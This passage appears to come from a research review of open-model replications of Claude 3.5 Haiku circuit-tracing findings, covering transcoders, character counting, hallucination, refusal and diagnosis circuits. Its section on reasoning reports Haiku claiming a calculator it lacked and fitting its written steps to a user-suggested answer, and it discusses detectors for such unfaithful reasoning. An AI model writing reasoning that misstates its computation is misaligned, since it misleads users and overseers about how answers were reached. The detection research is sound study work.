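| Gemma 3 4B (sparser transcoder) | 7% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7% | 51% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9% | 55% |

In several models, neuron features are a small part of the dictionary but about half of what is active at any moment.

The neuron features also seem to reflect the model best. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the real MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the MLP layer as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3. The other features reached only about 0.05. This matters for the accuracy of attribution graphs.

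Their other main argument is less secure because its evidence depends on the training method. When they trained two transcoders from different random starting points with one method, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. With another method, about 67,000 features appeared in both, and only about 13,000 of those were neuron features.

Transcoder features still capture things that neurons miss. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature that best detected it, and the text that activated that feature most strongly contained the phrase 76% of the time. For the best neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the figure was zero.

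### The counting curve across model families

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers more model families. It tested whether models predict newlines in web text wrapped to 150 characters, and used linear probes to find the layer where the character count is easiest to read. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean a perfect reading. The last column shows how much of the variation between the average activity at each count lies in just three directions:

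| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 410M (from EleutherAI) | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (range for Gemma 3) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

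Every model except GPT-2 has a fairly compact curve, though it usually becomes clearest later than in Haiku, where the count is already easy to read after layer 1. The Gemma 3 4B result matches the late spiral that Shabalin and Piotrowski found. T-Tech also found SAE features that peak at particular character counts, such as near 62 in Llama 3.1 8B and near 69 in Gemma 2 9B.

A model can have a readable character count and still predict line breaks poorly. The count is slightly easier to read in Pythia 160M than in Pythia 410M, but Pythia 160M predicts only 36% of newlines. T-Tech did not test which models use the count.

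The shape of the curve may also partly reflect the method. In Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the curve makes about one full turn in 150 characters, which is the width the researchers chose. Averages that change gradually often look like an arc or a loop when plotted along their main directions.

### Removing the count from Llama 3.1 8B

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the missing causal test on Llama 3.1 8B. They too found the character count most readable at layer 5, on a curve resembling a helix. When they removed the three directions that contain most of the curve, the model broke lines an average of 22.5 characters too early at a width of 150, up from 7.6. Removing three random directions made no difference. The test covers many documents and several widths, so it is level 4 evidence that Llama uses the count.

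It is weaker evidence that the helix itself matters, because removing these directions destroys whatever they contain, regardless of its shape. When Todd and colleagues instead removed the three directions they had used to define an ideal helix, the removal had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. When they extended the range to 300 characters, an ideal helix explained 18% of the variation, down from 69%, because the curve did not make a second turn.

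They also trained the model to bring its layer 5 activity closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where the breaks belong. This cut the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training it to represent the count along a straight line instead worked nearly as well, with errors of 7.9 to 8.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a clearer count, with the helix adding a little. Copying only the improved helix into the original model barely helped, so the training must have changed something else too.

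### Counting down in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct

The closest match for Haiku's boundary heads is in a much larger Llama model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One head's output peaks fairly early in the sentence, another's in the middle and the third's just before the end. Gurnee and Ameisen also led the Haiku study, so they knew what kind of mechanism to look for.

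A second task was closer to line wrapping. Each prompt contained random strings of equal length, and the model had to use the first two to predict where the third would end. The researchers took the activity at the closing marks of strings of 10 to 24 characters and copied it into prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing marks evidently hold the target length, much as newlines hold the line width in Haiku.

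In the three heads, the target length and the current position lie on two curves, which line up where the position equals the target. Dunefsky and colleagues identify this as the geometry of Haiku's boundary heads. The evidence for the alignment comes from comparing the heads' vectors, not from rotating the curves and observing the effect. The strings also have no next word that might be too long to fit on the line. Llama has a very similar way of comparing a position with a target, but these experiments don't test whether it uses this method to wrap lines.

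None of these open-model studies tests the last step, in which Haiku combines the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs for a line-break prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, but without an analysis. A direct test would be to keep the character count fixed, replace the features for "aluminum" with those for "tin", and see whether the line break disappears.

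## Hallucination, refusal, diagnosis and unfaithful reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues also traced what happens inside Haiku when it declines to answer for lack of knowledge, refuses a harmful request, works towards a medical diagnosis, or writes out reasoning that doesn't match its actual computation. Open-model tests of these findings are much less complete than the tests for rhyme or addition.

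A missing replication can mean that researchers tested for the mechanism and found it absent, that the open model can't do the task, or that nobody ran the test. Only a negative test is evidence that a model works differently from Haiku. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, copying all the activity at the newline from one poem to another hardly changed the rhyme. If the model can't do the task, there is no behaviour to trace, and a more capable model from the same family might still work as Haiku does.

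### Haiku's "can't answer" features

When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Guessing is expected from a model trained to continue text, so something must suppress it in chat.

In the graph for the apology, features that respond to any human-assistant conversation activate a group of "can't answer" features, so Haiku seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activation, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

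When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most effects required interventions far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

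The circuit may also explain how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar even though Haiku couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

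### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Four months before the Haiku paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE feature, they computed

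$$s = f_{known} - f_{unknown}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of names in that group on whose last token the feature is active. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, which rules out a feature that works only for athletes. They found the unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the sign reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-entity feature on "20 Angry Men".

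The researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer nearly all of them. Steering with the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

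The SAEs for Gemma were trained on the base model, but their features still influenced when the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused a distinction the base model had already learned.

They also found that some attention heads in the later layers, which retrieve facts about an entity from its name, attend more to names the model knows. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model less able to retrieve a fact as well as more likely to decline. Haiku's graphs could not have shown the effect on attention.

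| Part of Haiku's circuit | Ferrando and colleagues' evidence |
|---|---|
| Features for familiar and unfamiliar names | found in all three models |
| These features affect whether the model declines | supported by steering |
| "Can't answer" features are on by default in chat | not tested |
| Familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features | not traced |
| A familiar name with an unknown fact causes an error | not tested directly |

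The closest evidence on the last row comes from a feature in the older Gemma 2B that is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Among questions the model tried to answer, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. The model's activations therefore contain some information about when its answer is likely to be wrong, but this doesn't show that a familiar name caused the errors.

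Ferrando and colleagues' dataset could support a more direct test. An entity counts as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, so the dataset should include known entities with other facts that the model gets wrong. Researchers could check whether suppressing the known-entity feature makes the model decline questions about those facts.

### The same features at their normal values

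Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the two Gemma features also matter at their normal values.

With the original steering, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B still declined far more questions about unknown entities (79%, up from 33%). But when Che and Li set the unknown-entity feature near the top of its normal range, and only at the last token of the name, the share rose by just 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Raising the feature at that token to the original steering's level added 12 points. Much of the original 46-point effect may therefore have come from steering the tokens after the name.

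They also paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones and copied feature values between them. The result of copying is

$$\rho = \frac{E[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]}{\Delta}$$

where $c_0$ is the question about the known entity, $Z_0$ is the feature's own value on that question and $Z_1$ is its value on the matching question about an unknown entity. $Y$ records whether the model declines, and $\Delta$ is the normal difference between the two groups. A score of 1 would mean that the copied value alone accounts for the whole difference.

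Besides the two features, Che and Li tested a direction computed from the difference between the average activity on known and unknown names:

| What they copied | Normal difference | Reproduced by copying from unknown to known | Removed by copying from known to unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 27.7 points | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 27.7 points | 5% | 20% |
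| Gemma 2 2B, average direction | 27.7 points | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average direction | 44.8 points | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects for the individual features was clearly different from zero. In Llama, adding the direction was almost enough to make the model decline, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction had a large effect, but adding it did not reliably make the model decline.

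This result comes closest to showing that the hallucination circuit was tested for and found absent, but it covers only two particular features at one token. The results for the average directions suggest that both models do use information about familiarity, but that it is spread more widely than one SAE feature. The two-feature result also doesn't show that Gemma differs from Haiku, because Haiku's features might fail the same test, given how strong Lindsey and colleagues' interventions had to be.

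Intervening on single features also looks unpromising on Qwen. Che and Li cite a 2026 replication by Caio Vicentino in which steering one feature did not improve the model's calibration and removing several features increased hallucination.

### Unanswerable questions in ten open models

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related decision in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. It tested them on questions that had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

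The researchers measured each model's preference for answering just before it began to reply, as the highest logit for a word that starts an answer minus the highest logit for a word that starts an admission of ignorance. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this difference matched the model's actual response. Averaged across the models, the difference favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

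Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer and training the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. A median of 5.2% of the heads and MLP layers clearly mattered. Contributions to the output favoured answering through most of the network, even when the model eventually declined. Contributions favouring declining came mainly in the last fifth of the layers and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering.

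This result is less directly opposed to the Haiku finding than it looks. In Haiku, declining is the default, and a familiar name has to suppress it. Contributions to the output logits don't include the effect an early "can't answer" feature has through later layers. The questions also differ, because a missing sentence in a passage needn't involve an unfamiliar name.

The label "commitment-promoting" is also somewhat misleading. It covers parts that favour answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues removed these parts, the models' preferences switched from declining to answering in 31.7% of cases and from answering to declining in only 3.4%. Removing parts that simply pushed the models to answer should have had the opposite effect. The researchers explain that these parts help the models distinguish the two types of question.

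The study provides good evidence about which parts of open models affect abstention, but it doesn't test Haiku's circuit or cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy.

### Refusing harmful requests

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together because mixing them produces toxic gas. It will write one for either chemical alone, so the refusal depends on recognising that the combination is dangerous.

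Across many harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular dangers that feed into more general "harmful request" features, which promote refusal. The features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary text, and the general ones mainly to requests in a chat. They suggest that Haiku learned about separate kinds of harm during pretraining and that later training connected them to refusal. They also found several groups of refusal features, so describing refusal as a single yes-or-no signal is probably too simple.

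Small open models also refuse harmful requests, so the lack of tests isn't due to an inability to refuse. Earlier work on open models found a single direction with a strong effect on refusal. Che and Li used such a direction to check their method. Setting it to a value typical of refused requests raised refusals by 29 percentage points. This supports the last step of Haiku's mechanism when the direction is at normal values, but doesn't show how features for particular dangers lead to that step.

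Arora and colleagues came closer to tracing a circuit with ADAG, their automatic method for grouping features. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups responsible for a case of harmful advice and showed that these could be steered. This helps explain why the model complied, but it doesn't test the path from a recognised danger to a refusal.

### Reaching a diagnosis without naming it

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a short description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, and Haiku's answer was visual disturbances.

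The description suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but doesn't name it. In the graph, the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for its other signs. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active. Suppressing the preeclampsia features led Haiku to ask about decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

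The structure resembles that of the Dallas question, with preeclampsia in place of Texas, but several clues have to combine. Not all of the medical examples were this clear. In a case of possible heart disease, Haiku asked about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had compared how likely that symptom was under each diagnosis.

Neither case study in Hanna and colleagues' paper on *circuit-tracer* concerns diagnosis. The diagnosis finding is best treated as untested, since successful state-capital swaps in Gemma 2 2B don't show that the model has the medical knowledge for this task. A replication should first check whether an open model asks sensible questions about patients with possible preeclampsia. If it does, researchers could replace the preeclampsia features with those for a bile-duct disorder and see whether the next question changes to match.

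### Reasoning written to fit an answer

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found one case in which Haiku's written steps matched its computation and two in which they didn't. In the matching case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64. In one of the other two, it had to find the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

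In the third case, the user suggested that the final answer to a problem was 4. Haiku had to find the same cosine and then multiply it by 5. It worked backwards from the suggestion:

$$4 / 5 = 0.8$$

and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku's reasoning led to that answer instead. The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the suggestion in the first place, because that depends on attention.

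This is a form of backward planning, since the intermediate number has to suit a later answer. Hanna and Ameisen give it as an example of a complex planning task that Qwen3 models up to 14B struggle with, and say this prevented them from studying it. The result therefore belongs under "the model can't do the task" and isn't evidence that Qwen3's written reasoning is more honest. A model might fail to work backwards because it ignores the suggestion or because it can't do the division.

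Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether unfaithful reasoning leaves a pattern inside a model that a classifier could detect. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. For each sentence of a chain of thought, they chose a few tokens that the model had been uncertain about and that strongly affected what came next. They drew a small graph for these tokens, summarised it with a neural network, and compared the summaries with the model's representations of the written sentences. They treated a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

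The detector was right 69% to 78% of the time on four sets of questions, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points without the network that summarised the graphs, so the graphs' structure probably helped. But people labelled the training data using visible signs of unfaithfulness, so the detector may partly have learned what looks unfaithful to a person. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and most other subjects.

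This is evidence that circuit tracing can help detect unfaithful reasoning in an open model. It doesn't replicate the backward reasoning found in Haiku, because Shen and colleagues did not identify features for a suggested answer and change them to see whether the written steps also changed.

### Why there are so few direct tests

In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically studied unfaithful reasoning or refusal using circuits. The 2026 studies have partly filled this gap, mostly by building detectors or testing single directions rather than by repeating the experiments on Haiku.

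One obstacle is choosing which token to trace, because an attribution graph usually explains a single token and a refusal can begin in many ways. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", which gave Lindsey and colleagues a convenient starting point. The available transcoders are also limited. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features when they trained transcoders only on pretraining text, so transcoders made for a base model may miss these features.

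Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction that represents refusal in general instead of from one word. For questions about unfamiliar people, *circuit-tracer* can already trace back from a difference between logits, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues used. Researchers could draw graphs this way for questions about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan in an instruction-tuned Gemma or Qwen3 model and check whether features for the familiar name suppress "can't answer" features. Copying the features' normal values between the two questions would test whether the model relies on that connection.

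## Model size, model family, training and tools as explanations

The table below gives the best evidence from open models for each finding. At level 1, the model gives the right answer. At level 2, researchers find the expected features in the model. At level 3, altering those features changes the output as predicted, and at level 4, the same result holds over many prompts. The Haiku study didn't include the task in the row on articles, which tests a simpler version of the same kind of planning.

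| Finding | Open models tested | Level reached | Smallest model showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall through an intermediate fact | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | 3, with a low success rate over many cities in Gemma | Gemma 2 2B |
| Concepts shared across languages | Gemma, Llama, Qwen3 and others | 3 on a few prompts, 2 on many | Llama 3.2 1B, and research models with 178M parameters |
| Size and last digit of a sum on partly separate paths | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B | 4 in Llama, for a mechanism that does the same job; unclear in Gemma | Llama 3.1 8B |
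| Rhyme sound controls how the next line ends | Gemma, Llama, Qwen3 | 4 | Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B |
| Rhyme held at the newline | Gemma, Llama, Qwen3 | 4, for a sound rather than a word | Gemma 2 9B |
| Particular rhyming word chosen before the line | Gemma, Qwen3 | weak 3 | none clearly |
| Article chosen to suit the coming noun | Qwen3; weaker test in Gemma and Llama | 4 | Qwen3 4B, but reliable only at 14B |
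| Character count used for line breaks | Gemma, Llama, Qwen3 and others | 4 in Llama, 2 elsewhere | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Familiar names prevent "can't answer" | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 for part of the circuit, with strong steering | Gemma 2 2B |
| Recognised danger leads to refusal | Llama 3.1 8B and others | 3 for the last step only | unclear |
| Diagnosis reached without naming it | none | untested | – |
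| Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer | Qwen3 up to 14B | models can't do the task | none |

The last column doesn't list minimum sizes. Llama 3.1 8B appears in the row on addition, for example, because nobody has run the causal tests on a smaller model.

### Model size

Comparisons within one family come closest to isolating the effect of size. In Qwen3, larger models were better at choosing "an" and at rhyming. Both scores come from the models' outputs, so better tools for the larger models can't explain the difference. The transcoders also gave the larger models no advantage, since Hanna and Ameisen used 163,840 features per layer for every Qwen3 model, even though the 14B model's residual stream is five times as wide as the 0.6B model's.

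Models within a family differ in more than size. Their training data can differ, and developers often train the small models partly to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. Alibaba did this with the smaller Qwen3 models, and Meta with Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. A small model might therefore have a mechanism that it would not have learned from ordinary text alone.

The size a model needs also depends on the task. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with those that are common in training and where planning reduces prediction errors most. They suggest planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after simpler improvements run out. This would explain why Qwen3 8B is perfect at choosing "is" but unreliable at choosing "an", and why a 2B model can recall a fact through an intermediate step but shows no sign of planning a rhyme at the newline.

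Size alone is a poor predictor of whether a model holds a rhyme at the newline, even among Google's models. Patching the newline changes the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B but not in Gemma 3 12B, while steering the newline works in Gemma 2 9B, the smallest of the three.

Haiku can't be placed on any of these curves, because Anthropic has not published its size. Jacopin describes open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters as two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Haiku. This estimate comes from outside Anthropic and allows for anything from 60 billion to 2.6 trillion parameters.

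### Model family

Gemma 3 27B uses the newline to find a rhyme, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. According to Ma and Rui, Llama has 80 layers to Gemma's 62, and its residual stream holds 8,192 numbers at each position, compared with Gemma's 5,376. Qwen3 32B, which is close to Gemma in both depth and width, doesn't use the newline this way either.

One possible reason is how the models split text into tokens. The first lines in Ma and Rui's prompts end with a comma. Qwen3 and Llama 3 encode the comma and the line break as one token, while Gemma 3 encodes them as two. A separate line-break token might give Gemma a convenient place to store the rhyme.

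Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also have a separate line-break token but don't use it for the rhyme. The example couplets in *What's the plan?* have no comma at the end of the first line, yet newline steering had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Models in the same family share many things, including their architecture, tokeniser and much of their training data. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the cause of the differences between families is unknown. Researchers would have to train two models that differ in only one of these respects to find it, which is expensive at 27 billion parameters.

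Model family seems to matter much less for recall. Hanna and Ameisen note that Gemma 2 2B's circuits for multi-step recall look similar to Claude's, and the Dallas neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fall into much the same groups. Many kinds of model may learn this mechanism because so many questions require it. A rhyme can stay where it is until the model uses it, so there is less reason for every model to store it in the same place.

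### Training

During pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. If the text says "is an accountant" and the model gives "a" a higher probability than "an", its loss is higher for that prediction. But its input for predicting the noun still contains the correct "an", so the mistake never makes a later prediction harder.

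Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, suggest that teacher forcing gives models little reason to plan. Reinforcement learning may give them more, because the model writes its own text and receives a reward for the result. If it writes "a" before a noun that needs "an", it must either make a grammatical mistake or choose a different noun. A bad early choice can lower the reward for the whole answer.

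The hypothesis fits the Qwen3 results reasonably well. A model can predict the next token better if it knows that the noun is "accountant", so even pretraining rewards this kind of planning. Knowing the rhyme barely helps predict the start of a line, and Qwen3 shows little planning over that distance.

Some behavior that looks like planning doesn't require reinforcement learning. Newline steering also works in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Qwen3, instruction tuning helped the model choose "is" but didn't help it choose "an".

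Comparing base and instruction-tuned models is also an imperfect test. Instruction tuning can include distillation and imitating example answers as well as reinforcement learning, and any of these could cause a difference. *What's the plan?* also found that instruction-tuned models generally rhyme better than base ones, which could make them appear to plan more. A better test would compare one model just before and just after reinforcement learning, using couplets that both versions rhyme reliably. Anthropic hasn't said enough about Haiku's training to show whether the hypothesis applies to it.

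### Haiku's transcoder and the open ones

Researchers have examined open models with smaller dictionaries than the one Anthropic used on Haiku:

| Model | Type | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | 30 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 426,000 or 2.5 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 524,000 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | CLT | 16,000 or 20,000 per layer |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | CLT | 256,000 or 512,000 |
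| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | PLT | 163,840 per layer |
| Gemma 3 270M to 27B | PLT | 16,000 or 256,000 per layer |

Jacopin says the open CLTs are 10 to 2,000 times narrower than Haiku's. The larger ratio seems to come from comparing a single layer of the smallest CLT with all of Haiku's. That CLT, for Qwen3 0.6B, has about 450,000 features across all 28 layers, which makes the ratio less than 70.

Total feature counts for PLTs and CLTs aren't directly comparable, because PLTs often need a separate feature in each layer for a concept that persists through the model. The right dictionary size also depends on the model.

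The choice of dictionary can change a result by a factor of thousands. Jacopin tried to steer Qwen3 0.6B towards the same rhyming ending with two different CLTs. At the best steering strength for each, the probability of the injected word reached 0.009 with one and 0.0000015 with the other. The model was the same, so this roughly 6,000-fold difference must come from the dictionaries and the features chosen from them. With the more effective CLT, replacing one injected feature had raised the word's probability from 3.5 times its normal level to 33,860 times.

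Dictionary size could also explain why Haiku's planning features represented words and Qwen3's represented sounds. A very large dictionary might have room for a feature for each word, while a smaller one has only a few features for sounds. The difference may also lie in the models themselves. Nobody has studied Haiku with a smaller transcoder to see whether its word features disappear.

### What replacement scores measure

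The replacement score, the usual measure of how much of a model's computation a graph captures, is

$$\frac{I_{input}}{I_{input}+I_{error}}$$

where $I_{input}$ is the total influence on the output that comes from input tokens and $I_{error}$ is the total that comes from error nodes. If researchers prune the graph first, they count the contribution of each removed feature as error.

Errors build up along a path. If error nodes supply a fifth of the influence on every feature, a path of two steps preserves $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the influence from the input, and a path of four steps preserves 41%. Graphs made with PLTs tend to have longer paths, so they lose more of this influence. Error nodes are also more likely to hide a mechanism with many steps than one with few.

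In Lindsey and colleagues' August 2025 joint report, CLTs generally still outperformed PLTs when both had the same number of parameters. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a more accurate circuit, because a CLT can merge several real steps into one.

A transcoder can improve on one measure and get worse on another. The joint report describes fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the model's predictions would change less when the transcoders replaced its MLP layers. This reduced the mismatch in predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

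There is a similar conflict over skip transcoders, which add a direct linear route from the input of an MLP layer to its output, so the features only have to reproduce what that route can't. In the joint report, skip transcoders reproduced the MLP layers more accurately but usually had lower replacement scores, possibly because the direct route passed on errors from earlier layers.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, got a more favourable result with Gemma 3 1B. On one prompt about a fictional organisation's acronym, skip connections let PLTs and CLTs account for the same share of the influence with fewer features. CLTs again needed fewer features than PLTs. This measure rewards compact graphs, while the replacement score penalises reliance on error, so both results can be right. Anyone who finds a surprising circuit with one kind of transcoder should probably check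 it with the other.

### How to tell whether a mechanism is missing or hidden

A graph with no feature for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. When Hanna and Ameisen studied sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", they found features for the answer more often when it was 1, 2 or 3 than when it was larger. They couldn't tell whether the models represent small numbers differently or the transcoders had missed the features for larger numbers.

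Jacopin faced the same problem in an earlier search for places to study planning. The CLTs had clear groups of features for rhymes but none for types of code or for cooking. Jacopin thinks rhymes have their own features because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. He says the models may still plan in the other two areas in a form the search couldn't detect.

Patching can help resolve such cases because it copies all the activity at a chosen place, whether or not a transcoder has a feature for it:

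| Feature found at this place? | Does patching this place change the output as predicted? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model uses information held there |
| no | yes | the transcoder missed it |
| yes | no | the information is there but unused, or the model has another copy |
| no | no | the mechanism is elsewhere or absent |

The newline in Gemma 2 2B belongs in the last row. Jacopin classified every CLT feature active at the newline and found that features promoting the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. Patching at the newline also hardly changed the rhyme, so a better dictionary is unlikely to reveal a plan there.

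To investigate the unexplained number features, researchers could copy activity from a prompt whose answer is 5 into one whose answer is 7. If the model then output 5, the transcoder would have missed a representation of the number that the model can use.

A positive patching result needs controls, because disrupting a model can change its output in many ways. Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the rhyme word with zeros or with activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither control produced the target rhyme much more than 0% of the time, while patching from the right prompt produced it 96% of the time in Gemma 3 27B and 90% in Qwen3 32B for one pair of prompts. A negative result also needs caution, since a model may keep the same information in several places.

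Steering is a useful check when researchers can find the right direction without a transcoder. Tracing neurons is another, though a graph of neurons may still not show why an attention head attends to particular tokens.

Frozen attention caused this problem in the Qwen3 couplets, where Hanna and Ameisen needed interventions to find out what made heads attend back to the rhyme.

Neuronpedia's newer graphs for Qwen3 1.7B include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how OpenMOSS trains a second kind of dictionary that replaces attention as well as MLP layers. The method could help researchers trace how a model recalls facts or finds the opposite of "small". But Qwen3 1.7B plans and rhymes poorly, so researchers would need dictionaries for larger models to study planning this way.

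The tools used may well explain some gaps in the replication record, such as the missing arithmetic features in Gemma 2 2B and the lack of particular rhyming words in Qwen3. They can't explain why the newline matters in Gemma 3 27B but not in Llama 3.1 70B, because researchers found that difference using patching and steering, without transcoders.

### Transcoders for larger open models

The largest open collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December. It has transcoders for every layer of the base and instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters. For the 27B model, the wider transcoders have about 256,000 features in each of 62 layers, or roughly 16 million in all.

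The instruction-tuned versions are useful for studying refusal and hallucination. McDougall and colleagues trained the base models' transcoders further on conversations in which Gemma generated the replies. The resulting transcoders may therefore represent features of chat that earlier ones, trained only on ordinary text, did not capture.

Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. Because CLT features can write to every later layer, Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, needs 351 sets of output weights, while Gemma 3 27B would need 1,953. McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute required by starting from their trained single-layer transcoders, but training a CLT still took much more compute than training those transcoders.

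The *circuit-tracer* library can already draw graphs with the Gemma 3 PLTs, but Hanna and colleagues warn that the code needed for these models is still experimental and is slower and less memory-efficient.

Options for large Qwen and Llama models are much more limited. The library's Qwen3 transcoders stop at 14B, so Hanna and Ameisen could study only the outputs of Qwen3 32B. Its Llama transcoders stop at 1B, although other groups have made some for Llama 3.1 8B. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a release for Llama 3.3 70B, but *circuit-tracer* lists no transcoders for it.

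*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes CLTs for "Llama-70B" with a dictionary of 65,536 features. It is unclear which model this was, because the paper gives 1.4 trillion training tokens, the figure for Meta's original 65B model, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion. The CLTs were trained on only 100 million tokens, while Hanna and Ameisen say transcoders for language models may be trained on billions. *circuit-tracer* doesn't include these CLTs, so other researchers can't yet use them to test Llama 70B.

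### Couplets in Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B behaves more like Haiku on couplets than any other open model of its size or larger. It now has transcoders, but nobody seems to have published an attribution graph for one of its couplets. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demo uses the instruction-tuned 27B model, but it focuses on safety-related features.

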